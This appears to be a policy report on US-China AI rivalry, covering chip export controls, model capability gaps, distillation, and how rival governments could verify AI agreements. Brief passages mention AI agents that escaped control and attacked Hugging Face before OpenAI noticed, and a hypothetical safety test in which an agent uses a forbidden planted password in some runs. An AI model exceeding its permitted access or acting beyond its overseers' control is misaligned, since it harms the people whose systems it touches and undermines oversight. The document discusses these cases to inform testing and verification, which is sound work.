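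Secret sabotage has a different problem, which is that the target may not recognize it as sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues see an advantage in how often training runs fail unpredictably, because this gives attackers cover. But a company that blames a failed run on a software fault will try again, and its government will not learn that it has crossed a line. Rendall and colleagues warn that hidden cyberattacks could also lead a state to enter a confrontation unaware that an enemy had already compromised its systems.

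Sabotage can deter only if each side can see what the other is building. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says stability depends on both sides having enough visibility and enough ability to do damage. A government with poor information might miss a real attempt to build superintelligence, or attack a data center that was only running AI models for customers.

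## Whether the United States can keep a lead

The United States will probably keep its lead in the most capable AI models for the next two or three years, but only by a few months. American companies have far more chips than their Chinese rivals, and export controls help preserve that advantage. Chinese companies make up part of the difference by using their chips efficiently, renting others abroad and learning from American models. A lead this short is valuable to a company that sells coding tools, but it could bring lasting dominance only if AI made AI research much faster. If American companies slowed down, China would soon catch up.

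### How far behind China is

Epoch AI, a research organization, combines many tests into one score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and has used it to compare the best American and Chinese models since 2023. More recently, Epoch AI (2026) compared open models with closed ones. The leading open models are mostly Chinese, so this comparison is a rough guide to China's position, but it leaves out China's closed models.

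Two government bodies have run their own tests. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing center, compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with American models in five fields, including mathematics and software engineering. Britain's AI Security Institute looked only at hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), which compares DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, with older American models.

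Other estimates express the US lead as a difference in scores. Stanford University's AI Index 2026, summarized in Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026), is one example. Bloomberg Intelligence used LiveBench, a set of questions and puzzles, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gives scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares individual companies' spending on compute, since reliable national totals are scarce.

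| Source | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023 to 2025 | Best American and Chinese models on many tests | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | Best closed and open models on many tests | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, May 2026 | American models and DeepSeek V4 Pro in five fields | About 8 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | American models and two Chinese open models at hacking | 4 to 7 months |
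| Caixin Global, April 2026 | Best American and Chinese models | 2.7 percent |
| The Business Times, October 2026 | Best American and Chinese models on LiveBench | 3 percent |
| Tom's Hardware, November 2026 | Best American and Chinese models on Artificial Analysis's index | 65 points to 47 |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | Compute spending by Anthropic and by MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined | More than ten to one |

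The gap between the American and Chinese scores is 3 percent in the October row and 28 percent in the November row, but China did not fall that far behind in a month. The rows come from different tests, Artificial Analysis had just changed its method, and American companies had released stronger models.

Even for a single model, the estimated gap depends on the choice of test. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro about two months behind American models, while CAISI put it eight months behind. V4 Pro scored 97 percent on a mathematics competition where OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100. On abstract puzzles that were mostly kept from the public, it scored 46 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 79. Developers can tune a model for well-known tests, so hidden ones are usually better evidence. CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results, but it is part of the US government, which wants to be ahead. The Decoder's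 *China is falling behind in the AI race* notes that CAISI found the gap widening while Artificial Analysis found it roughly steady.

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, caused the most excitement. It beat the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI at building the visible parts of websites, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). A week later, the American and British testers published their results on its hacking ability (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). Kimi K3 on average reached step 17 of a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, while the best American models reached step 28.5. It also tried to exploit 41 flaws in software used by the Chrome browser but never gained full control of the target, while the best American models gained full control for about 20. Kimi K3 was still clearly better than GLM-5.2, and it completed the whole network attack in one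 of ten attempts.

### Why months, scores and chips disagree

A gap in months measures how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level, so it depends on when the leader improved. The open models in Epoch AI's comparison were four months behind on average. But they were also 8 points behind, which is about what OpenAI gained between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, released more than eight months apart. These figures can both be right because American progress came in bursts. The top score barely moved between August and early November 2025, then jumped. An open model that had just passed the old level counted as only a few months behind, even though the leaders had moved well beyond that level.

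The percentage gap between two models' scores depends on how hard the test is. Two students can both get nearly full marks on an easy exam even if one is much better than the other. CAISI corrects for this by estimating the difficulty of each task. On its scale, GPT-5.5 would solve more than nine in ten of the tasks that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving, a much larger difference than 3 percent suggests.

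An advantage in chips can take time to have an effect. A company with few chips can sometimes match a rival's latest model, because repeating a discovery takes less computing power than making it. But the company will struggle to run as many experiments for its next model or serve as many customers. The chip gap is therefore a better guide to the next few years than to the present.

The right measure depends on the decision. A bank needs to know the gap in months if it wants to fix its software before criminals can download a model as good as today's best. A business choosing between two models needs their scores on work like its own. These tests mostly cover released models, so when a company holds back its best model, its rivals look closer than they are.

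### Four years of chip controls

Washington first restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking machines to China in October 2022, with the stated aim of slowing China's military modernization. The first limit depended partly on how fast chips exchanged data, so Nvidia made versions for China with slower connections. In October 2023 the Commerce Department restricted those versions too, using a limit based on a chip's computing power relative to its size. It also required licenses for shipments to more than 40 other countries, to stop middlemen from passing chips on to China, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023).

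In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a much broader rule that would have required licenses for AI chips worldwide and sorted countries into tiers. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule. At the same time, it warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips could break American law, as Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) explains.

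Trump then changed course on sales to China itself. His administration blocked the H20, a weakened Nvidia chip made for Chinese buyers, in April 2025 and agreed in July to let sales resume. In December he said Nvidia could sell China the much more powerful H200, but Beijing turned it down to protect its own chipmakers.

Chinese companies could also rent chips they could not buy. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a discussion from January 2025, the chip analyst Dylan Patel said ByteDance, TikTok's owner, was a top customer of several American cloud companies. He pointed to Malaysia, which had added around three gigawatts of data centers in a few years, about as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. He thought much of it was for ByteDance and other Chinese companies.

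The rule of November 16, 2026 targets this rental market. A supplier now needs a license to ship advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if it knows the center will give a Chinese company access to a large amount of computing power. The limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Chips sent to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil also need a license, unless the recipient is headquartered in the United States and reports to Washington.

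Suppliers have to find out who the data center's customers are and who owns them. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) warns that if the center refuses to answer, the government will presume the supplier knew about a forbidden use. The rule can also apply to chips already in place if the center starts renting them to Chinese companies, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Officials will consider license applications case by case, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), so the rule is not a complete ban.

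A rough calculation suggests that a Chinese company limited to 750 H100 chips could not train a frontier model. Running at 40 percent of their top speed, the chips would take about seven months to repeat the training of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and about seven years to repeat that of GPT-5, based on Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. The GPT-5 estimate is speculative.

The limit applies to a single data center or to several linked ones, so a company could perhaps still get useful work done by renting smaller amounts of computing power from many separate centers. That would be awkward for training one large model but good enough for small experiments or for answering customers' questions. The rule also exempts systems that recommend products or videos, and inspectors may find it hard to tell what a customer is doing with the chips.

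### How a chip limit is meant to work, and how it fails

AI companies use chips to run experiments, train their final models and run those models for customers. Most of their compute spending goes on experiments, according to Epoch AI. A company with a tenth as many chips as a rival can test fewer ideas, so it will tend to find improvements later. It can also serve fewer customers, which leaves it less money for the next model.

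Chip limits fail when the rival smuggles or rents the chips. They also fail when the rival learns to manage with fewer chips, as DeepSeek did. It released its R1 model within months of OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model, and probably trained it with about a tenth of the compute used for o1, though Epoch AI calls its o1 figure a guess.

These savings close the gap only if they help the company with fewer chips more than its rival. When DeepSeek publishes a better method, OpenAI can use it too, and with ten times the chips it stays ahead. Epoch AI therefore doubts that better methods alone can make up for a tenfold shortage. Training on a stronger model's answers, however, mainly helps the company that is behind. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that such training shrinks the shortage severalfold but does not eliminate it.

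The last way around a chip limit is for China to make the chips itself. This is slow, and the controls on chipmaking machines make it slower. But if it works, American limits will stop mattering to most Chinese companies.

### Whether the controls slowed China

People in the Chinese industry have complained about the shortage. Tang Jie, who heads Zhipu AI, said the gap between the two countries might be widening. In November 2026 Reuters reported that his company had delayed releases because it had less access to advanced chips, and Bloomberg reported that data centers in the region had spare computing power, according to Tom's Hardware. Both reports are what one would expect if Chinese customers were losing their rented chips.

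Tom's Hardware also suggests that the lag of Chinese models, now three to six months, could grow to as much as nine. That estimate is weaker evidence because it combines the effects of the chip rules with those of new defenses against copying.

Others think the controls have failed. In Business Standard's *China's AI advance creates 'death zone' for rival US model makers*, the Beijing analyst Poe Zhao argues that China now has "a repeatable system" for building models near the frontier. The article counts five major Chinese releases in eight weeks in summer 2026. Robert Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence credits the gains to Chinese researchers' skill at tuning models for Chinese chips, and The Business Times reports that the gains raise questions about whether the controls are useful.

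The effect of the chip export controls is hard to measure because nobody can observe how China would have done without them. China has good models, but it might have had better ones, or had them sooner, if its companies could have bought all the chips they wanted. The gap between American and Chinese models has been fairly steady since 2023, which could mean that the controls had little effect or that they held back a rival that would otherwise have caught up.

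US chip restrictions give Chinese AI developers a reason to switch to Chinese chips. Most AI developers write for CUDA, Nvidia's software, which makes it hard to move to another company's chips. DeepSeek is now moving its code to Huawei's equivalent. Once it has done so, other Chinese companies can follow with much less work, and Nvidia may not win them back even if the United States lifts every restriction.

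However, China was trying to build its own chips long before the first controls on AI chips. It set up its first national chip fund eight years earlier, in 2014. The controls gave Huawei customers it would have struggled to win from Nvidia, but the limits on chipmaking machines made it harder for Huawei to supply those customers.

The two effects will probably arrive at different times. Chinese laboratories are short of chips now, and domestic supply will take years to catch up. Epoch AI thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years and is less sure about what comes after. The controls may therefore preserve the American lead for now but make China a stronger competitor later. That is a good trade for someone who expects AGI by 2029, but a doubtful one for someone who expects a decades-long contest for markets.

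### The dispute over copying

Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distillation, which means training their models on the answers of its Claude models. After Moonshot released Kimi K3, Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, accused the company of copying an Anthropic model, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Washington threatened sanctions.

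Distillation does not need much data. Epoch AI reports that about 4 billion tokens were enough to pass on many of DeepSeek R1's skills to smaller models, and that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude.

Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that distillation explains their progress. The Chinese government has responded to the broader American accusations by claiming that Washington wants a monopoly on AI. Outsiders cannot easily judge the claims about Claude, because Anthropic holds the records of who used it. Both sides could be partly right, because a company might have trained on a rival's answers and still owe most of its progress to its own engineers.

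American companies use distillation too. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's cheaper "mini" models were distilled from its larger ones. The American complaint is that Chinese companies distilled other companies' models without permission.

Distillation can bring a company close to the developer whose model it copies, but it is a poor way to take the lead. Smaller distilled models can perform much worse than the original. R1 scored 79.8 percent on a set of competition mathematics problems. After training on R1's answers, a model with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) scored 72.6 percent, but one with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9 percent. Distilled models may also do well on the tests their makers had in mind and worse on other tasks. To reason well across many kinds of task, a model usually needs training by trial and error, which requires chips.

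American companies are making their models harder to copy. Anthropic described stronger defenses in October 2026, and laboratories increasingly hide the steps a model takes to reach its answer, which are especially useful for training other models. If Chinese models fell further behind in 2027, it would be hard to tell whether the cause was reduced copying or the new chip rule, which took effect only weeks after Anthropic's announcement.

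### Whether China wants the same thing

Some Chinese laboratories have the same goal as OpenAI. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that his company aimed to build AGI. Eddie Wu, the head of Alibaba, described AGI in September 2025 as a step toward superintelligence.

The Chinese government's plans, including AI+, focus mostly on applying AI. Epoch AI sees signs in the latest five-year plan that Beijing is becoming more interested in AGI, but interest does not guarantee funding for data centers. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organization GovAI, complains that Americans often mistake China's ambitions for achievements (Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*).

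China's AI laboratories may not be able to afford their ambitions without much more state money. Lea counts more than 1,100 large language models in China's home market and thinks the country's AI industry could remain unprofitable until 2030. Many of the companies are cutting prices to survive. They would struggle to match American spending even if Washington let them buy any chip.

Low prices suit the government's aim better. Business Standard reported that in August 2026 one complex task cost $0.03 with DeepSeek V4 Flash and $3.15 with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. A factory owner in Indonesia may not care that the American model is seven months ahead if the Chinese one can do the job for a hundredth of the price. The United States could keep its lead in the best models and still lose most of the world's customers, which would be a defeat if winning means that the world runs on American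 technology.

The two aims overlap, though. Factories and offices need chips to run AI, so the controls hold back China's industrial plans as well as its laboratories. A large network of data centers built for ordinary business would also help if Beijing later decided to pursue AGI seriously.

### Whether controls make Beijing bargain or refuse

China has responded to American export controls with its own. In December 2024, a day after Washington tightened its chip rules, Beijing banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in chips and weapons. China has even more control over rare earths, because it refines most of the world's supply.

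The clearest case of an export control leading to a bargain came in 2025. On September 29 Washington extended its trade blacklist to companies at least half owned by those already on it. Within two weeks China announced much wider restrictions on rare earths. Trump and Xi then met in South Korea. China agreed to remove many of its restrictions on rare earths and the United States lowered tariffs, according to UnHerd's *Can Trump make a deal with Xi on Taiwan?* (2025). Washington also suspended the new blacklist rule for a year, according to *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year* (Swanson, 2025).

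Beijing learned from this that it could get an American control lifted by retaliating. G. Venkat Raman, a professor at the Indian Institute of Management in Indore, argues in The Indian Express' *Why the Trump-Xi bonhomie doesn’t mean an end* that China's hold over minerals has made pressure more damaging for Washington and given both sides more reason to bargain. But the 2025 bargain was about trade, and neither side offered to make AI safer in return for chips or minerals.

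The September 2026 summit is better evidence about AI. Washington showed no willingness to relax its chip controls, according to *Constructive detente, enduring rivalry*, an editorial in Hong Kong's The Standard, yet China agreed to the AI dialogue and the incident channel. The controls did not stop Beijing from accepting talks, but they may not have been the reason it accepted, since China had been asking for joint work on AI for years. Progress by Chinese companies may also have made Beijing more willing to talk. George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, predicted in August that the new models from Moonshot and Alibaba would make Xi feel he had "more cards to play".

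The November meeting in Shenzhen was a harder test because Washington announced the data center rule three days before it, and the rule took effect on the day the two presidents met. The Commerce Department said that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the work on the rule and wrote it. Treasury Secretary Bessent also leads the AI dialogue with China.

China's commerce ministry said it was strongly dissatisfied and threatened countermeasures, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. Xi met Trump anyway, and in its account of the meeting China promised more cooperation on AI. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) noted that the account did not mention chips.

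Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, thinks Beijing was being practical. In NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, she calls Trump "Xi's best option" for stopping more controls, because other American officials want to go further than he does. She advised Beijing not to bring back its limits on rare earths, because doing so would wreck the trade truce. China had not brought them back when the leaders met, but its suspension of the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony was due to expire later that month.

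On this evidence, chip controls give Beijing a reason to keep talking to a US president who has relaxed them before. They also give it a reason to refuse anything that would keep its companies in second place, such as a slowdown while the controls remain. An agreement that required each country to declare its chips would also be awkward for China, which would have to reveal those it had obtained despite the controls.

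Washington could try to trade chip sales for safety measures, for example by allowing more sales if Chinese companies tested their open models for dangerous abilities before release. Trump weakened its bargaining position when he told Fox News in November that the United States might allow sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. If China expects to get the chips anyway, it has less reason to give anything in return.

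A trade would also require Washington to decide how much of its lead it could safely give up. Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States would have to be before it could safely slow down, and nobody had a clear answer. The policies she looked at implied that a larger lead was always better. If Washington believes that, Beijing has little reason to think that any concession on safety would get the controls lifted.

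## What can be agreed without trust

In September 2026, David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, argued against a deal with China. He told Fox News that AI was unlike the nuclear standoff with the Soviet Union because nobody could check whether China kept its promises. "In this case, we don't have trust and we can't verify," he said, according to the Associated Press.

His objection is much stronger against some agreements than others. If China secretly broke a limit on training AI models, it could build a large lead before Washington noticed, whereas failing to report an accident would mostly save it embarrassment. An agreement needs more checking when a cheat would gain more by breaking it and when the other side would suffer more before finding out.

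Sacks himself evidently thinks some unverified promises are worth having. Before the Beijing summit in May, he thought talks on common interests were worth exploring, and he cited the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons as an earlier success, according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' says US, China could find AI common ground*. That statement has no procedure for checking compliance.

The agreements below run from those that need the least checking to those that need the most.

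### Warnings of incidents

A government that promised to report AI accidents could cheat by staying silent. It would avoid embarrassment and keep its systems' weaknesses secret, but gain no lasting advantage in AI. The other country would be no worse off than if it had never signed, as long as it kept watching its own networks.

A country attacked by another country's AI agents would often find out without a warning, because a hacking victim can see the intrusion in its own records. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack before OpenAI realized that its agents were responsible. If Beijing found American agents in a Chinese power company and had received no warning, it would know that Washington had either kept quiet or failed to notice.

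A false warning would do more harm than silence. A government that had ordered a cyberattack could blame it on escaped AI agents and ask the victim not to retaliate. The victim could ask for the agents' instructions, network addresses and times of activity, and compare them with its own records. It could also check whether the attack stopped when the other government claimed to have shut the agents down. A skilled intelligence service might still fake all this evidence, so after a warning the victim should be slower to retaliate but keep investigating.

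### Exchanging test methods

If the United States and China exchanged methods for testing AI models, one side could cheat by sending useless methods in return for good ones. The other side could discover this by running the methods on its own models. If the two governments traded one method at a time, either could stop after a bad trade and would have lost very little.

Test results are harder to check than test methods, especially for China. American testers can download a Chinese open model and repeat a test on it, but Chinese testers cannot do this with a closed American model, and Anthropic and OpenAI restrict access to their services in China. Beijing would therefore have to trust American results more often than Washington would have to trust Chinese ones.

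The bigger danger is that a rival learns something useful from an honest exchange. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) assesses four research areas for four risks: that cooperation could advance the most capable AI in general, help a rival catch up or pull ahead, reveal other national secrets, or give a rival a chance to do damage. The table summarizes the results.

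| Area of research | Advances AI in general | Helps the rival's AI | Reveals other secrets | Gives a chance to do damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ways to verify claims about AI | Unlikely in most cases | Avoidable in most cases | Possible, for example if inspectors learn how a data center protects itself | A rival could hide a flaw that lets it fake compliance |
| Shared protocols, such as standards for reporting incidents | Very unlikely | Very unlikely | Avoidable if the protocols stay general | No direct chance, though states may bend standards in their own favor |
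| Shared infrastructure, such as software and computers for research | Possible, but probably a small effect | Unlikely to go unnoticed | Possible if it builds on national systems | A rival could misuse the computers or hide a flaw in the software |
| Methods for testing AI models | Only indirectly | Possible, if they include ways to get the most out of a model | Likely for tests of hacking, unlikely for tests of bias | Possible if testers get special access to models |

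Bucknall and colleagues judge that cooperation is less challenging on verification and protocols than on infrastructure and testing. They do not rank the areas within each pair. They also do not assess how much good each kind of cooperation would do, so a harder area could still be more worth the effort.

Bessent expects the two governments to use the AI dialogue to exchange methods for testing models, which Bucknall and colleagues rank among the harder areas for cooperation. It would be easier to agree on a definition of an AI incident and on what each side must report. Bucknall and colleagues suggest doing this under the heading of protocols, and it would fill a large gap in what the two governments agreed in September.

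Some test methods are still safe to share. Suppose an American laboratory wants to know whether its agent obeys limits on its access. It gives the agent a programming job inside a sealed copy of a company network, forbids it to touch one machine, and leaves a fake password for that machine where the agent will find it. The agent uses the password in 12 of 200 runs. A Chinese laboratory could use this method to look for the same fault in its own agents, but the method would not make those agents better at hacking. The American laboratory would only need to keep the exact wording and the fake password private, so that nobody could train a model to recognize the test.

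Suppose a laboratory wants to know how much damage its model could do in the hands of a skilled criminal. Given simple instructions, the model finds security flaws in 10 of 100 programs. The testers then write better instructions, give it extra software tools and let it try each program many times, and it finds flaws in 40. The second result is a better estimate of the danger, but the testers have also found a way to make the model four times as good at finding flaws. A rival that learned their method could try it on its own model the same day.

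These numbers are invented, but Bucknall and colleagues give a real example of the problem. Testers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and some developers have since built the instruction into their products. In the hacking example, the laboratory could share the score of 40 and a description of the programs while keeping the recipe secret. China would then know that the danger existed, but not whether the Americans had tested the model as hard as they claimed.

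The United States faced a similar choice in the early 1960s, when it gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorized nuclear explosions. Bucknall and colleagues note that the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing secrets about the weapons. By that standard, a country could share the sealed-network test but not the hacking recipe.

Even a limited exchange could reduce suspicion without requiring either side to believe everything it hears. The columnist in The Korea Times wants each government to see what the other fears from AI and how it is responding, so that neither can use ignorance as an excuse for recklessness.

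### Human control of weapons

A promise to keep people in control of weapons is much harder to check. A drone that waits for a person's approval looks the same as one that does not, and an army could remove the approval step with a software update. That would let its drones act faster and keep fighting after an enemy jammed the radio link to their operators.

Monitoring large data centers would not help much to verify limits on AI for narrow military tasks. Small AI systems are often enough for such tasks, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025). The other side would have to rely on evidence from spies, military exercises and captured drones, and much of it would come only after a war had started.

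A rule like this works best when each government would want to follow it anyway. That is mostly true of nuclear weapons, because a leader who let software launch them would give up personal control over the most important decision a government can make. Governments may still feel some temptation to automate retaliation. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a partly automatic system, so that it could strike back even if an attack had killed its leaders. But neither the United States nor China has an obvious reason to want a computer to decide on a first strike, so the Lima statement is useful even without inspections.

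Drones are different because an army that waited for human approval could lose to one that did not. If Trump and Xi did agree to keep people involved in military decisions generally, as Bessent says, the agreement would be least reliable in fast combat. It could still affect what officers learn in training and which weapons each army buys in peacetime.

### Limits on training and deployment

Sacks's objection is strongest against limits on building AI. Two governments might agree not to train any model with more than a set amount of computation, or not to use a new model until it had passed certain tests. A country that secretly broke such an agreement could gain a military or economic lead while its rival held back.

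Such a limit would therefore need reliable checks from the start. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) thinks a pact could work without trust if it had shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. But the brakes can work only if someone notices that a country has exceeded the limit.

Breaking a limit on public releases would be easy to notice, because anyone could see the new product. Secret use is harder to detect, because a government could run a forbidden model inside its own hacking agency, or a company could use one to speed up its research, without showing it to outsiders. Open models are a further problem, since nobody can recall them once they are released.

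### How inspectors could check a limit on training

Baker and colleagues divide verification into two tasks. Inspectors have to check that a developer has described its declared work accurately and that this work follows the rules. They also have to check that the developer is not doing other work in secret, whether in a known data center or a hidden one. A developer needs only one gap to cheat, so the system is about as strong as its weakest part.

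**Counting chips.** Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialized chips, which few companies can make. TSMC produces almost all of the most advanced processors, three firms make the memory they need, and only ASML makes the most advanced chipmaking machines. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) argues that inspectors could therefore follow every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored data center. As China builds up its own chip industry, the inspectors would need access to Chinese factories too.

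Chips already in use are harder to count. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace many of the rest, but that about a million might remain unaccounted for. Most of that million probably belong to ordinary businesses, but a tenth of it would be enough to fill a very large secret data center.

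Satellites can usually find a data center with 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which uses about 10 megawatts of power and needs large cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building its size. A data center with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 chips fits inside a 12-meter shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten base their estimate of what satellites can see on a single public analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

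Whether a hidden data center matters depends on where the two governments set the limit on training computation. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared would limit the computation anyone could use to train a model. The lowest limit is 10²⁴ calculations and the highest is 10²⁷, a thousand times as many. Running at 40 percent of their top speed, 10,000 H100 chips would reach the lowest limit in about three days and the highest in about eight years. A government could easily use a hidden site of that size to break the lowest limit, but the site would be little use for breaking the highest.

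The highest limit is the easiest to check, but it also allows the most powerful models. It would permit more than ten times the computation that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used for GPT-5. Any fixed limit will also become less useful over time, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. The governments would have to keep lowering it, and as they did, smaller data centers could be used to break it and cheating would be harder to detect.

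A government that wanted to cheat would also hide its data centers. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that someone could put 100,000 H100s or their equivalent under the sea, but a mine or an ordinary-looking industrial building would be much easier. That many chips need about 130 megawatts of power, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). Inspectors could look for that demand on the electricity grid, but a reactor like those on some aircraft carriers could supply it off the grid. Koopmanschap and Barten think hiding a site this large would be difficult, though they cannot rule it out.

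Inspectors could visit declared data centers to count the chips and make sure nobody had moved any. They could also demand to see a suspicious building at short notice. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would require owners to switch off any chips whose use inspectors could not check well enough. Inspectors or approved equipment would confirm that the chips stayed off. Shutting down chips this way would need very little new technology, but it would be expensive for the owner. A company that had spent billions of dollars on a data center would object strongly, and so would its government.

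**Records of computation.** A developer could also keep records of how it trained a model, including the code, the data and copies of the model saved during training. An inspector would choose random stretches of the training, repeat them on a trusted computer and check the results against the saved copies. If 5 percent of the stretches were false and the inspector repeated 60 of them, the chance of finding at least one false stretch would be about 95 percent (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). This assumes that repeating a false stretch always exposes it, but a clever developer might invent records that pass the test.

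The records could be accurate and still leave out a secret training run. Inspectors could look for one by comparing the power the chips used with what the declared work should have needed, but these measurements are imprecise. If they were off by 5 percent in a data center with 100,000 chips, the owner could use 5,000 chips for something else without inspectors noticing.

All these checks would have to protect company secrets. Baker and colleagues propose doing the analysis on computers that both sides have secured. The developer would make sure that only a short answer, such as "pass" or "fail", left the room, and the inspectors would check that nobody had tampered with the machines. American and Chinese companies would still worry about letting the other country's inspectors near their most valuable models.

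### How much of this is ready

Baker and colleagues interviewed 18 experts and identified six methods that could each help check large AI projects. The table shows what each method would do and the main problems the team found with it in 2025.

| Method | What it could show | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | Signed records of what each chip did | Existing features are probably open to hacking, and better ones may require new chips |
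| Taps on the connections between chips | Whether the data passing between chips fits the declared work | The best version needs redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and repeated training runs | Whether the declared work is real and accounts for the chips' activity | The methods are imprecise and parts of them remain unsolved |
| Whistleblower programs | Violations that employees report | Employees may be loyal or afraid |
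| Interviews with employees | Violations that employees reveal by mistake | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Violations that spies or intercepted messages reveal | Other countries may not believe the evidence |

The methods that rely on people could start soonest. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates human intelligence, which includes spies, leaks and interviews, as highly feasible within a year. Large projects also have many potential witnesses. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google 1,254 to its Gemini models. But AI is taking over more of the work, so future projects may need fewer people. A Chinese engineer who reported a secret state project would also risk far more than an American who reported a company, so Washington might learn less from whistleblowers than Beijing would.

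The technical methods will probably take years. Baker and colleagues think governments should develop and try them on a small scale, then have expert hackers attack them, before manufacturing the equipment. Precise checks might need a sensor for every AI chip, which would mean making and installing millions of them. If inspectors relied on security features inside the chips that turned out to be faulty, owners might have to replace the chips. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

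Very little money has gone into solving these problems. Baker and colleagues mention $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one leading family of devices, and another $2 million to $10 million expected from funding announced in 2025 for a broader range of hardware. American companies spend more than that on data centers every hour. Some of the technology may not exist yet because so little has been spent on developing it.

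*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the traffic where a group of AI computers connects to the outside world, without placing a monitor on every chip. The two sides would not need to agree on a processor they both trust, which would be very difficult for countries that suspect each other's chipmakers. But the method would only produce raw evidence for someone else to analyze, and it would not help find hidden data centers.

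Koopmanschap and Barten are more optimistic about tracking new chips and monitoring known data centers than about finding hidden ones. But they assume that each country enforces the rules properly at home, and they do not work out how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. They also do not settle what should happen after someone finds a violation. Baker and colleagues list possible responses, including sanctions and a matching violation by the other side, but these could end the agreement.

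Sacks is right that, for now, the United States could not reliably verify a strict limit on training, but he goes too far if he means that it never could. Brundage and Werner point to the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. The two governments had signed a treaty in 1974 limiting the size of such tests, but did not bring it into force until 1990, after they had agreed on how to verify it. Bucknall and colleagues consider verification research one of the easier areas for rivals to share. Washington and Beijing could start it without agreeing to limit anything, but it could take as long as the nuclear treaty did, and AI developers expect to build far more powerful systems much sooner than that.

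### Ships, hackers and unanswered calls

In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships often harassed each other. Captains steered toward the other side's ships to make them turn away, and crews pointed guns at each other. In 1968, a Soviet bomber crashed near an American aircraft carrier after flying low past it. The two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in 1972. It banned mock attacks and required ships to signal their intentions, but did not limit the size of either navy.

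The agreement worked fairly well. Dangerous encounters became less common, and officers from the two navies met every year to discuss complaints, even after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. In 1985 the political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones called the agreement a "quiet success". Neither navy needed inspectors, because each ship's crew could see what the other ship was doing. Both also had a reason to comply, because a collision could kill sailors on either side.

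An AI incident channel could copy the regular meetings between specialists, but it would be harder to tell who was responsible for an incident. A warship flies its country's flag, while an AI agent can attack through rented computers in several countries, and the company that owns the agent may not know what it is doing. A rule about AI incidents will therefore lead to more genuine confusion than a rule about ships, and the two governments will need technical experts to work out what happened.

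The 2015 agreement on cyber theft tested a Chinese promise more directly. Barack Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would carry out or knowingly support the theft of business secrets to help its own companies. They did not give up ordinary spying. In the months before, Washington had signaled that it was considering sanctions on Chinese companies.

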